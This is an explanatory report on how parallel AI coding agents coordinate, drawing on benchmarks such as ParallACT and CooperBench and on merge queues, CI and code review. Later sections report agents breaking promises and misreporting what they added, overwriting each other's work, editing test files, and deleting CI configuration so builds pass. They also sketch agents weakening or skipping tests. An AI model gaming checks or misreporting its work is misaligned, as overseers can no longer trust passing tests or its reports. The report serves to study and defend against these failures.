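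The benchmark contains 155 pairs of requests from 11 open-source projects. The first request in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, an existing collection of programming tasks. The second is something another developer might plausibly want from the same code. The researchers built 27 of the pairs themselves and had GPT-5.6 Sol write the other 128, which they reviewed by hand.

They call 85 of the pairs contradictory, although each has a solution that satisfies both requests. In a pair from Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, one request changes the rules for valid variable names, and the other asks the same function to accept names with dots in them. The remaining 70 pairs are complementary, meaning the two changes have to fit together. In a pair from the security scanner Vuls, neither change is useful alone for a certain kind of network switch, because the first agent has to make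 the program recognise the switch and the second has to make it list the right software for the hardware it has recognised.

A contradictory pair had to pass five checks before it entered the benchmark:

1. The original code fails the tests for both requests.
2. A reference solution to each request passes that request's own tests.
3. Applying the two reference solutions one after the other fails the combined tests.
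4. Merging them with Git also fails the combined tests.
5. A separately written joint solution passes the combined tests.

For a complementary pair, each reference solution must fail a test of the finished feature on its own, and the two together must pass it. The checks ensure that every pair has a solution, so agents can't fail because the task was impossible.

### How much the agents lose by working apart

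The researchers gave both requests to one agent to find an upper limit on the success rate. They then gave the requests to two agents that worked at the same time in separate copies of the codebase. They combined the two agents' code in three ways: applying both sets of edits, merging with Git, and having a small AI model resolve the conflicts. A pair counted as a success if any of the three results passed the tests for both requests.

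Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. Three open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, attempted all 155, each in two different harnesses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests, averaged over the six open-weight combinations:

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
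|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two agents, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| Each knows that the other exists | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| They can send messages freely | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| They exchange messages at set points | 22 | 71 | 27 | 64 |
| They can send messages and know both requests | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |
| One works after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |

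With 50 contradictory pairs, each pair is worth two percentage points, so the three middle rows for Opus differ by only a few pairs. The open-weight models made many more attempts. On contradictory pairs, knowing that another agent existed did not help them, but messages brought a small gain that is unlikely to be chance. The messages in the table went through a shared file. Opus did somewhat better with private inboxes, reaching 32% and 77% when it used them at set points. But on the contradictory pairs, this used more than twice as much computing as one agent doing both jobs, measured in weighted tokens (tokens are the units of text that models process).

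The ceiling is only 62%, even though every task has a solution, because the single agent often wrote something slightly different from what the tests required. This caused most of its failures, and when the researchers let it run the tests, it satisfied both requests in 98% of contradictory pairs. When they let two unaware agents run the tests, each for its own request, each agent passed its own tests in 98% of pairs, but the combined code passed both sets in only 38%. Better coding would hardly have helped these agents, since nearly all of them had already done what their own principals asked.

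### Taking turns

The cheapest remedy in the table is to let one agent finish before the other starts. This raised Opus's score on contradictory pairs from 16% to 54%, at almost the same cost as working in parallel. On the Ansible pair, Opus failed in every parallel arrangement, even when both agents knew both requests. It succeeded whenever the agents took turns, because the second agent could add its feature to the function the first had already changed. Giving each agent another turn cost much more and brought no clear improvement.

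If a hundred agents take turns and each needs ten minutes, the last one starts after sixteen and a half hours. But only agents working on the same code need to take turns, and most changes don't overlap. Mediratta and colleagues conclude that turn-taking is infeasible in a large project, which would be true if every agent had to wait for every other.

Projects already do something similar when a maintainer merges one of two conflicting pull requests, and the author of the other usually has to update the branch and adapt the change. Among the contradictory pairs that Opus attempted without awareness, at least one agent satisfied its own request 98% of the time, so a maintainer would nearly always have had one change to merge and another to send back. ParallACT stops at the merge, so its 16% is the share of pairs that worked without a second attempt. A project that allowed a second attempt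 would probably do better, though it would repeat some of the work.

### Messages, promises and overwritten work

The messages between Opus agents were mostly relevant. The agents discussed the code or interface they shared in 88% of contradictory conversations and 76% of complementary ones. They also usually messaged each other before editing anything.

The agents read their messages too late. They had to run a command to check for them, and most did so only at the start and end of their work. Recipients never read about a third of the messages, and they read only 21 to 23% before making their first edit. Agensh avoids this delay by delivering new notes while agents work. However, the CooperBench experiments below show that prompt delivery does not solve the whole problem.

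On contradictory pairs, the agents reached a concrete agreement in 59% of conversations, but 61% of the runs with an agreement still ended in a merge conflict. The agents had agreed on what the code should do but not on who would write it. Sometimes both edited the same function to implement the same design, and differences in variable names, quotation marks or import order were enough to cause a conflict. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the contested code.

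In 58% of the parallel failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's changes passed their own tests, but no combination of the two worked. Nearly all of these caused a Git conflict, so maintainers would at least have noticed. More worryingly, 53% of the failures on complementary pairs merged cleanly and then broke because the agents had chosen different names, inputs or data formats.

Mediratta and colleagues found that combining the changes more cleverly recovered little of the loss. But the model they used to resolve conflicts has only half a billion parameters, and its makers trained it for trivial clean-up. A capable agent that could read both requests might repair far more, but the experiment did not include one. Cursor now takes a similar approach, giving each conflict to an agent that wrote neither change.

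When agents took turns, one sometimes overwrote the previous agent's work, removing at least half of the lines it had just added. This happened in 23% of hand-offs on contradictory tasks and 5% of hand-offs on complementary ones. The first agent's request still worked in 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one.

When Mediratta and colleagues gave agents the edit history, overwrites doubled from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. The researchers had expected agents to be more careful if they could see who made a change, since a human developer might read a colleague's commit history to work out what the colleague wants and avoid interfering. The transcripts suggest that an agent often compared the other agent's edits with its own request and took them for a failed attempt at the same task. Without the history, it was more likely to treat the code as existing behaviour and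 build on it. The history also let an agent restore its own earlier version with a single Git command.

The extra overwriting modestly reduced the share of pairs that satisfied both requests, from 54% to 50% for Opus and from 60% to 53% for the open-weight models on contradictory pairs, but it favoured whoever worked last. A history that also gave the request behind each edit might prevent the misunderstanding, but the researchers did not try one.

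### Giving the contested code one owner

Messages worked much better when each agent also received the other's request. In 85% of these conversations about contradictory pairs, the agents named one of themselves as the owner of the contested code, and merge conflicts fell from about two thirds of runs to less than a fifth. An owner who knows both requests can write a sorting call that serves both people, while the other agent leaves that line unchanged, so Git has only one version to merge.

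This kind of ownership lasts for one change, whereas a code-owner file gives a team a lasting right to review part of the project. In 15% of the conversations, ownership went as far as one agent doing all the work and the other withdrawing. That is a reasonable way to add two sorting options, but it doesn't help a company that wants to divide a large job.

Runs with an owner succeeded 61% of the time and runs without one 29%. The second figure is unreliable because only about seven of the 48 conversations named no owner. The agents were also not assigned to these conditions at random. The gain from 32% with the best ordinary message system to 56% when agents knew both requests is unlikely to be chance. However, the researchers also told these agents that both requests had to work after the merge, and gave them a command that waited up to 90 seconds for a reply. The clearer goal or the chance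 to wait may explain part of the improvement.

### Agents that know they are teammates

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether agents cooperate better when they know from the start that they have a partner. Each of its 652 tasks pairs two features for the same open-source library. Each agent saw only its own feature, but its instructions explained that a partner was working on another branch, that the two branches would later merge, and that it had to prevent conflicts. Any message an agent sent appeared automatically in its partner's next prompt.

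Two GPT-5 agents with one feature each still completed only 183 of the tasks, while one GPT-5 agent with both features completed 315. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the numbers were 168 and 307. Although agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication, the message channel did not significantly change the number of tasks completed. It did reduce merge conflicts for most models.

One of the failed runs closely resembles the sorting example. The template library Jinja has a function that groups items. One agent had to add an option for treating capitals as different letters, and the other an option for reverse order. They exchanged ten messages and over 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. The first agent correctly had the capitals option off by default, but the second wrote that it was on, and neither noticed the difference. Khatua and colleagues distinguish agreeing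 on where to edit from agreeing on what the code should do, and their agents were much better at the first.

The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination failed. In 42%, an agent explained its plans but its partner acted as if it had not been told. In 32%, an agent broke a promise, for example by reporting that it had added a check that was missing from the merged code. The remaining 26% were failures to share information or answer questions. Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which the agents began with a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs, but pairs that plan early may also differ in other ways.

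In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline was inevitable if every added agent brought another feature that had to work, but the observed fall is steeper than independent failures would produce. If each agent succeeded independently 83% of the time, all of them would succeed in about 69% of tasks with two agents, 57% with three and 47% with four.

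Newer models have narrowed the gap. In CooperBench (2026), the project's May update, a single GPT-5.5 agent completed 56% of tasks and a pair sharing a Git repository completed 51%. The pair was hardly faster, taking about three and a half minutes instead of just under four. In 32% of pairs, both agents ended up with the same change because they had pulled in each other's work until only one feature was left. A team in which one agent led and integrated both features completed 61 to 62%.

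Flaws in the benchmark caused some of the failures. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) judged 183 of the 652 pairs to be broken, often because a hidden test required something that the written request didn't mention. In one, the request named an option "compress" but the test required "compression". On the remaining pairs, two equal agents completed 59.1%, a single agent 66.3% and the team with a leader 74.4%, the same order as before.

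Du and colleagues also propose a system, Relic, for dealing with broken promises. After repeated trouble, agents suggest rules, such as requiring a review whenever someone changes an interface. Once the group adopts a rule, the harness can enforce it. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the valid CooperBench pairs, two agents using Relic completed 28 pairs, a single agent completed 26, and two agents without Relic completed 13.

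In a separate experiment, new agents on a software project passed 25.4% of the behavioural tests without any inherited rules, 34.6% when they could read rules from an earlier group, and 41.2% when the harness also enforced those rules. Access to the rules accounted for more of the gain than enforcement did. Agents with different principals are unlikely to vote on common rules before every pull request, so a project would have to set the rules for them, as many already do for human contributors.

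### What selected pairs can show about large projects

ParallACT and CooperBench looked for requests that would interfere with each other, so their results show what agents do when requests conflict, but not how often that happens. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) came closer to measuring how often it happens, using the history of Django, a popular Python framework for building websites.

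Researchers took pairs of pull requests that Django had accepted and that changed at least one file in common. For each pair, they had an AI agent solve both tasks from the same starting version of the code, without seeing its solution to one while working on the other. Then they merged the two solutions and counted interference only if a test passed with each solution alone and failed with both together. This happened once in 834 runs on 417 pairs.

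An earlier version of the grading had shown much more interference. The researchers had tested each separate solution only on its own task's tests, but the merged code on both tasks' tests, so a solution that broke the other task's tests by itself looked harmless until the merge. Agents had also edited some of the test files. Almost all of the apparent interference disappeared once the researchers removed those edits and ran the same tests every time.

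The single case in 834 probably understates the danger. Xia and colleagues excluded pairs whose original human-written changes conflicted in Git, which was the most common reason for rejection in a sample they examined. They also used only accepted pull requests, which their authors and reviewers may already have made compatible. This left out any incompatible request that a maintainer refused or that somebody withdrew after a discussion.

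Agents nearly always ran into the incompatibility when the researchers created it themselves. The researchers chose 12 real helper functions in Django and had a script rename each one, add a required input or change the form of its result while an agent wrote new code that used the old version. In 105 of 108 runs, the merge succeeded but the combined code failed. The study found interference in most tasks only among these constructed ones, although Mediratta and colleagues cite it as finding interference in most tasks overall.

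A short, accurate message about the finished change rescued 89 of the 108 runs. Messages helped far less in ParallACT, perhaps because both agents were still deciding while they wrote, and much of what they sent arrived after the other had begun. Xia's agents received a complete description of a final decision, and only one side had to adapt.

Neither study estimates the risk in a busy repository with many unreviewed changes. Their results are consistent with a project in which most pairs of changes are harmless and a few fail almost every time unless somebody intervenes. Xu and colleagues found conflicts in 19.8% of same-agent pairs, but that figure does not measure this risk either, because it counts textual conflicts and includes branches that were merely out of date. Xia and colleagues propose recording agents' parallel work before anyone reviews or repairs it, which would give a much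 better estimate. These records should also cover groups of three or more changes, because changes that work in every pair can still fail when all of them are combined.

### How people negotiate a change

Human contributors can settle a design before they write the code. For a small change, someone opens an issue, and others can object, mention related work or ask for a different interface. Linux developers do much of this on mailing lists, where a patch often opens the discussion. For larger changes, some projects require a design proposal. In a Python Enhancement Proposal, for example, an author explains the change, the reasons for it and the alternatives, and an elected steering council or its delegate accepts or rejects the proposal.

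Geng and Neubig point out that software engineers already had branches, CI and code review for controlling parallel work. Those tools apply once somebody has written code. With an issue or a proposal, people can deal with a request earlier, when changing it means editing a few sentences.

In the sorting example, both people could post an issue before their agents began. A maintainer who noticed both issues could ask for one function with two options and give the job to either agent. The other agent would then write its code against an interface that was already fixed, a situation close to the one where Xia's short message worked so well. The discussion would also stay where a third person could find it, whereas the messages in ParallACT went only to the two agents.

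Before starting work, an agent can search open issues and pull requests, describe the interface it plans to change, and wait for an answer if the change affects other people. But agents could flood the issue tracker with these announcements, and some projects now let only collaborators open issues. This restriction protects maintainers' time, but it also prevents outsiders' agents from opening an issue to announce their plans before they write code.

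People also ignore messages and break promises. Khatua and colleagues write that human teams, unlike their agents, usually become more productive when they gain members, but they compared agents only with other agents. Even if people are no better at conversation than agents, there is a case for copying the human customs, because the agents in these experiments decided too late and left nobody in charge of the shared code.

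### When both requests cannot be met

Negotiation between agents works best on matters that neither principal cares much about, such as the name of an option or who edits a file. Some requests, however, are incompatible. Du and colleagues found such a pair in CooperBench, from the image library Pillow. One was to keep a file's read-only status when a program saves the image under another name, and the other was to make the destination writable by default before saving. The library cannot do both with the default settings.

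Khatua and colleagues had written a joint solution for that group of features, and it passed all the tests. If Du and colleagues are right, the tests did not detect a contradiction that is visible in the text of the requests. A group of agents could likewise produce code that passes every test but, without any warning, fails to do what one of the principals asked for.

Often the best answer is for an agent to propose an option that lets each user choose, but somebody still has to pick the default, because many users will never change it. Neither agent has the authority to pick it, because an agent can't give up the other principal's request and can give up its own principal's only if that principal agrees. Putting it to a vote among agents would also be unfair, since one principal can run fifty of them. Letting the last edit win is worse, because the losing principal may never learn that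 there was a dispute.

The decision should go to the people responsible for that part of the project. In an open-source project these are the maintainers, and in a company they may be the team that owns the code or a manager above both principals. An agent that discovers such a conflict should stop work on the contested part and report both requests, what each would change for existing users, and any compromise it can see. Those people can then consider things the agents may not know, such as a promise to users or the work of supporting another option. The principal whose request is rejected can usually keep the change in a private copy, as de Icaza's team does with its improvements to Godot.

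## Testing changes before and after they merge

When changes are combined in a codebase, their principals usually have no dispute. Maintainers then only need to know whether the combined code works, which an ordinary CI run often doesn't establish.

Suppose two agents start from the same main branch, CI passes both of their changes, and a maintainer merges one and then the other. CI tested each change against the main branch as it stood before either merged, so nobody has run the combined code. The two changes may be as incompatible as the deletions in the text-cleaning example.

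*Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) reports how often changes conflicted in the code for Uber's Android and iOS apps, at a time when people wrote nearly all of it. The study counted a real conflict when a change worked by itself, the changes ahead of it worked without it, and all of them together broke the main branch. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two changes to the same part of the code and 40% with 16. Delay also raised the risk, and a change that was between one and ten hours behind the main branch had a 10 to 20% chance of breaking it.

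### From bors to GitHub's merge queue

The remedy is to test the exact code that the main branch will contain before merging it. In *Not Rocket Science Rule* (2014), Graydon Hoare, a former technical lead of the programming language Rust, writing as graydon2, traces the idea to a team he worked with around 2001. A colleague there called it "not rocket science" because it seemed so simple to him. The rule is to "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests". Hoare later found that hardly anyone followed it. Projects with CI either merged first and tested afterwards, or tested a change in isolation and assumed the combination would work.

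He therefore wrote a small program for Rust called bors, which works as follows:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request.
2. bors merges it with the current main branch on a temporary branch.
3. A group of test machines runs the suite on the result.
4. If every test passes, bors moves the main branch forward to that commit. Otherwise it leaves the main branch alone and posts the failures on the pull request.

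The last step in bors is a fast-forward, so the main branch receives the exact commit that passed the tests. According to the bors instructions (Mozilla, 2013), if somebody changes the main branch during the test, the fast-forward fails and bors reports an error instead of merging untested code.

In the text-cleaning example, bors would merge the first deletion and then test the second on top of it. A test for double spaces would fail, and the second programmer would learn of the problem before any user did. Without that test, bors would merge both deletions.

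Elsewhere, developers often had to apply the rule by hand. GitHub's *Pull request merge queue public beta* (2023) describes how they updated their branches before merging and waited for a new CI run. If another pull request merged first, they had to start again. GitHub's merge queue automated this work and became generally available in July 2023. It removes a pull request that fails and notifies the author. By 2024, more than 500 GitHub engineers were using the queue to merge 2,500 pull requests a month into one large repository (GitHub, 2024).

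### How many changes a queue can take

A serial queue tests one change at a time, so if the test suite takes ten minutes, the queue admits at most six changes an hour. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues give an example in which a thousand changes arrive in a day and each needs half an hour, so the last one waits more than 20 days.

Testing changes in batches raises the limit, but the whole batch fails if one change in it is bad. If each change fails independently with probability p, a batch of n passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

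| Changes in the batch | Passes if 2% of changes fail | Passes if 10% of changes fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% |
| 10 | 82% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% |
| 50 | 36% | 0.5% |

The queue can split a failed batch in half instead of returning it to its authors. It tests the first half and merges it if it passes, then tests the second half on top of the new main branch, and keeps splitting whatever fails until it has isolated the bad changes. At a 2% failure rate, 50 changes need about 11 test runs on average. With a ten-minute suite, that takes under two hours, compared with more than eight hours to test each change separately. At a 10% failure rate, they need about 36 runs, so splitting saves much less time. Real batches need more runs than these averages because changes that work alone can fail together, and a test that sometimes fails at random can make the queue split a good batch.

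Batching also weakens the guarantee, because the queue tests the batch as a whole but not every commit inside it. If the third change contains a bug that the fourth happens to fix, the batch passes, and the bug comes back when somebody reverts the fourth.

### Testing on a guess

A project with spare machines can test later changes early by guessing whether the earlier ones will pass. If changes A, B and C are waiting in that order, an optimistic queue runs three tests at once: the main branch with A, with A and B, and with all three. If all the tests pass, the three changes merge in the time of one test run. If A fails, the queue discards the other two runs, because they included A, and tests B and C again without it.

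GitHub's merge queue and GitLab's equivalent both work like this, with a fixed limit on how many changes they test at once. *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* (Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser, 2025) explains that Zuul, another CI system, halves its limit whenever a change fails. Zuul therefore wastes fewer runs when many changes are failing.

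Uber's SubmitQueue, already in production when Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described it in 2019, also prepares for failures. While change A is still being tested, SubmitQueue can test change B both with and without A, so it has a useful result whether A passes or fails. Covering every possibility takes 2ⁿ − 1 builds for n changes, or seven builds for three changes and 1,023 for ten. SubmitQueue therefore uses a statistical model to predict which changes will pass, and runs only the builds it is most likely to need.

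A build in a speculative queue is needed only if its assumptions come true. If 98% of changes pass, the build of the fifth change that assumes the first four will merge is needed 92% of the time (0.98⁴). If only 80% pass, it is needed 41% of the time, so most such builds are wasted. A team that sends poorly checked agent code to the queue therefore slows down everybody behind it.

SubmitQueue also works out which parts of the software each change affects, so unrelated changes don't wait for each other. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was handling tens of thousands of changes a month from more than 4,000 engineers. But it had been cancelling an estimated 40 to 65% of its builds before they finished, usually because a newer build looked more promising. Better predictions and a minimum probability for starting a build cut CI resource use by about 53%.

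SubmitQueue can now also let a small change, B, merge before a slower change, A, that is ahead of it in the queue. If B passes both with and without A, it can merge while A is still being tested. The build containing both changes has already covered the code that will be on the main branch if A merges later.

### Running fewer tests

Uber's analysis of affected parts could also reduce testing by limiting it to the tests that a change could influence. A correction to a help page does not need a test of the payment system. But this approach can miss connections that the build tool doesn't record. If one program writes a file and another reads it, neither may list the other as a dependency, so the test that would fail might not run when the file's format changes.

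Rust's developers don't rely on a selected subset of tests to decide whether to merge a change. According to the rustc-dev-guide's *Testing with CI*, each push to a pull request starts a light suite that takes about 40 minutes, and the full suite runs only once the change reaches the front of the merge queue. A team member can combine several pull requests with trivial changes, such as spelling corrections, into one "rollup" and test them together.

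In the compiler project, Carlini's test program had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could recognise when it had broken something. Sixteen independent samples of 10% would together cover about 81% of the tests, and sixteen of 1% only about 15%. Samples give an agent quick feedback while it works, but they can't replace a full run before merging.

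### Merge queues under the load of 2026

Rust still uses the original rule. Rust Blog's *Infrastructure Team 2025 Q4 Recap and Q1 2026 Plan* (2026) reports that a rewritten version of bors now merges all pull requests to the main Rust repository. A full run takes about two hours and only one can run at a time, so the project can merge about ten pull requests a day, counting a rollup as one. In mid-November, Rust's public queue page listed 54 pull requests and estimated that clearing them would take four days and two hours, or just under two hours each. One entry near the front was a rollup of 23 pull requests.

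Uber tries to catch bad changes before they reach the shared test machines. In *Agentic SDLC at Uber*, company engineers Medisetty and Huda (2026) report that more than 70% of Uber's pull requests now involve agents. They demonstrated a workflow, not yet in use everywhere, in which an agent stops at a draft pull request. Before the change goes to CI, the agent fixes problems found by automatic code analysis, starts the app in a simulator, compares a screenshot with the design, and checks that the app works with the server in a trial environment. Uber can also schedule routine clean-up by agents for Sundays, when CI has spare capacity, and limit how many of the resulting changes await engineers on Monday.

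Other companies use GitHub's merge queue, and GitHub has had trouble keeping up with demand. GitHub (2026) began expanding its capacity tenfold in October 2025 and decided by February that it needed to plan for thirty times the current load, mainly because of agents. Since October, GitHub has recommended a new interface for programs that merge pull requests or add them to a queue, designed for busy repositories where merges are slow. Accounts with permission can also use this interface to bypass a project's rules, so an agent's account should not have that permission.

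A merge queue can itself damage the code. On 23 April 2026, a fault in GitHub's merge queue made later merges silently undo earlier ones. It affected projects that squashed each pull request into a single commit, when a group contained more than one pull request. The fault affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories, and GitHub could not safely repair all of them automatically. The lost work was still in Git's history, but the main branches were wrong. Later test runs might not expose such a loss, because undoing a whole pull request usually removes its tests as well.

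### When the main branch may stay broken for a while

During its browser project, Cursor at first required every commit to be completely correct, then dropped the requirement. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that under this rule, one typo or changed interface could stop the whole system. Many workers left their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Once Cursor let workers commit despite small errors elsewhere, they could continue their own tasks, expecting another agent to fix the error soon. Errors kept appearing, but their number stayed small and steady.

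A strict merge queue would have struggled with the volume. At 1,000 commits an hour, a ten-minute test suite run serially would have to test about 167 commits at a time. If 2% of commits are bad, a batch of that size would pass about 3% of the time. Still, Lin does not report trying a merge queue, which would have rejected bad commits before other workers ran into them. Some of the stalling may have come from requiring correct work on top of a main branch that was already broken.

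For releases, Lin proposes a separate "green" branch. An agent would regularly take a snapshot of the main branch, fix its errors, and publish the result to the green branch. Lin doesn't report an error rate or any results from such a branch. The plan depends on agents fixing errors at least as fast as they introduce them, and on tests that show when the snapshot is clean.

Under those conditions, a temporarily broken main branch is acceptable for a prototype, a research project or an application that nobody installs straight from the main branch. Rust allows something similar for some of the tools and documentation that it tests alongside the compiler. Except in the week before a release, these may fail in the nightly version, which then ships without the broken tools. A broken main branch is a bad idea for a website that publishes every merge, a library that other projects build from its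 latest code, or any software that may need an urgent security fix, because a fault would either reach users at once or delay a repair.

The compiler project instead became stricter. After new features began breaking old ones, Carlini added CI and enforced it so that new commits could not break working code. He gives no count of breakages before and after. When he later tried hard to remove the compiler's remaining limitations, new features and repairs still often broke existing features. CI can keep such a change off the main branch, but the agent still has to find one that works. By then, Carlini thought the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

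### What passing tests leave out

A merge queue prevents only the breakages that its tests detect. In *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often tests miss relations between pull requests. They wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real projects, with 32 or 33 in each queue. Some conflicted, some were useful only together, and some should not have merged at all. The public tests missed 12% to 42% of these relations, depending on the project. The researchers confirmed the missed ones with hidden tests.

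Each group of related pull requests was scored on the number merged as a share of the most that could safely merge, or zero if an unsafe combination was merged. A simple merge queue, which took each change in turn and accepted it if the public tests passed, scored 47.8% overall and 5.4% on groups with a hidden relation. It did not produce a completely safe result for any of the 18 projects.

AI agents that could examine the whole queue did somewhat better. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest overall score, 66.6%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest score on the hidden relations, 32.4%. But 226 of the 324 agent runs, about 70%, ended with an unsafe merge, and another 59 merged nothing. When the researchers told the agents how the pull requests were related, the overall scores rose to between 77.5% and 99.1%, so much of the difficulty seems to be noticing the relations. Xiong and colleagues built these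 queues to contain far more traps than an ordinary one, so the failure rates don't measure how often real queues go wrong.

An agent can also make tests pass without meeting the requirements they check. Suppose a test checks that a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, and an agent's change breaks the lock. CI will pass if the agent repairs the lock, but it will also pass if the agent changes "five" to "fifty" in the test, marks the test to be skipped, or writes code that recognises the test's account name and locks only that account.

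Carlini's compiler contains a milder example. To start Linux on one family of processors, it had to produce a piece of code no larger than 32 kilobytes. Its output was over 60 kilobytes, and the agents could not shrink it, so the compiler calls GCC for that part. Carlini calls this cheating. The goal was a compiler written from scratch, but a test that only checks whether the kernel works still passes. He concludes that tests for autonomous agents must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

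Agents have interfered with tests in other projects too. In the Django experiment by Xia and colleagues, some agents edited test files, and in the slop study, one pull request deleted the CI configuration so that the build would pass. These cases don't show how often this happens. An agent may do it without intending to deceive anyone, because changing a test is one way to follow an instruction to make the tests pass.

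### Keeping the tests out of the contributor's hands

A contributor, human or agent, who can change both the code and its tests can decide what counts as working. Contributors still need to be able to add tests, because whoever fixes a bug is best placed to write a test that would have caught it. It seems reasonable to accept new tests freely but require independent approval before a change weakens or deletes an existing one. A code-owner entry for the test folders can enforce this, although it also requires approval for new tests in those folders. Some edits to existing tests are legitimate, for example when the owners decide that an account should lock after ten failed logins instead of five.

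CI should also take its configuration and existing tests from the main branch, not from the proposed change. An agent can attach screenshots and test results to its pull request, as Uber's agents do, which can help a reviewer see what it tried, but the project should still run the checks itself.

Hiding tests from an agent makes it harder for the agent to write code for the tests instead of the task. Factory's validator kept its checks hidden for this reason. Hidden tests have to match the written request, however, or they will reject good work, as some in CooperBench did.

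A cruder safeguard is a minimum running time. The Rust project configures its merge queue to treat a CI run as a failure if it finishes in under ten minutes. A full run takes about two hours, so a much shorter one probably means that the tests were skipped, whether by accident or on purpose.

### Undoing a change that others depend on

Some bad changes will pass every test and merge. If somebody notices at once, the simplest repair is a revert, a new commit that undoes the old one. After a few hundred more commits, reverting becomes difficult because later changes may have edited the same lines, causing a Git conflict, or may call a function that the revert would remove. A revert can break the main branch like any other change, so it should go through the queue too. Rust's queue in November included a revert of recent changes to a text-handling function, with the same priority as ordinary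 pull requests.

Somebody first has to find the bad change, usually by bisecting. A programmer takes an old version that worked and a new one that doesn't, tests the version halfway between them, and repeats this on whichever half contains the fault. Searching a thousand commits takes about ten tests, or an hour and forty minutes with a ten-minute suite. At the pace of Cursor's browser project, agents would add more than 1,600 commits in that time, so it makes sense to stop merging into the affected part of the code during the search.

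Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, hundreds of changes merged within minutes. Each had passed its tests, but together they made the app much slower. Engineers spent several hours bisecting before they had a short list of changes that might be responsible. New changes kept making the problem worse, and Uber eventually had to block the main branch while engineers investigated.

Bisecting works best if every commit builds and runs, so Cursor's tolerance for errors makes it harder. When the halfway version fails for an unrelated reason, the programmer can't tell whether it contains the fault and has to try a neighbouring one. Large batches cause similar trouble, because the commits inside them may never have worked separately. Rust keeps the finished build from each merge partly so that developers can bisect later without compiling everything again.

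When two changes cause a fault only in combination, bisecting identifies whichever merged second. In the text-cleaning example, that would be the second deletion, although its author was no more at fault than the first. Reverting either deletion would restore the software, but it is usually better to revert the one with less code built on top of it.

If too much code depends on the bad change to remove it, developers can fix forward by writing a new change that corrects the fault. This can take days, and users should not have to wait. A project that keeps its earlier releases can redeploy the last good one while developers work on the fix in the main branch. If every commit has passed the tests, as SubmitQueue guarantees, the project has many more versions to choose from. Some developers also put new features behind a switch, so that an operator can turn one off without changing the code.

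Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches. A company can give a new version to 1% of its users, watch for crashes and complaints, and then widen the group. The chance of catching a fault depends on how often it occurs and how many visits the trial covers. If a fault occurs once in a thousand visits, a trial of 1,000 visits has about a 63% chance of showing it, and a trial of 10,000 visits will almost certainly do so. Rust instead releases changes in its nightly version first, then the beta and then the stable one, so people who chose to take the risk find many of the faults.

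A staged release needs time between stages. When agents produce a new version every few minutes, there is no time for this unless the project releases much less often than it merges. Staged releases also work poorly for faults that nobody notices, such as a page that exposes other people's messages. Restoring an older release does not correct records that the newer one has already written, so a change to stored data needs a tested way to undo it, or at least a backup, before the first 1% of users receive it.

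## Reviewing more changes than people can read

A merge queue can test as many changes as a project has machines for, but a reviewer still has to decide whether each change belongs in the project. Agents now write changes much faster than people can read them.

### What review does besides finding faults

Suppose an agent adds photo uploads to a website's contact form. The code works and the tests pass. A reviewer who knows that no one on staff has time to check the photos for illegal material would still reject the change. Another might like the idea but point out that the site already has code for storing files.

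Review also spreads knowledge. A second person who has read the code can repair it when the author is away, and the author may learn from the comments. Lamb (2026) writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that he used to enjoy reviewing because it helped his projects and taught him new techniques.

Approval makes someone besides the author responsible for a change. *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026) recommends that authors supply the evidence that a change works, so that review can focus on risk, intent and accountability. An AI reviewer can look for faults, but it can't be held responsible for an outage, and it usually retains no memory of the code after the session ends.

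Reviewers could keep up when changes took much longer to write than to read. If a change takes four hours to write and twenty minutes to read, one reviewer can review the work of twelve authors. An agent that writes the same change in five minutes keeps four reviewers busy.

### The backlog at Apache DataFusion

DataFusion is a query engine that developers use to build databases and data-analysis tools. Lamb is one of its maintainers. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October.

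In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) writes that he used to think every contributor deserved a review, because opening a pull request took real effort and showed commitment to the project. By the autumn this was no longer true. He describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and others that submitted more than 500. He thinks most of these people meant well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may not realise how much work that creates for others.

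Lamb's comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he doubts that the contributors learned any more from these exchanges than he did. Long-standing contributors waited weeks for a review, and larger projects, such as improving the order in which DataFusion combines tables, slowed down. Lamb admits that his habit of starting too many things at once was partly to blame.

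In October he announced that he would prioritize reviewing changes from people who use DataFusion, earlier contributors, authors whose change another contributor has already approved, and owners of GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. He concedes that newcomers will find it hard to build a record if nobody reads their first attempts, but expects motivated ones to find a way.

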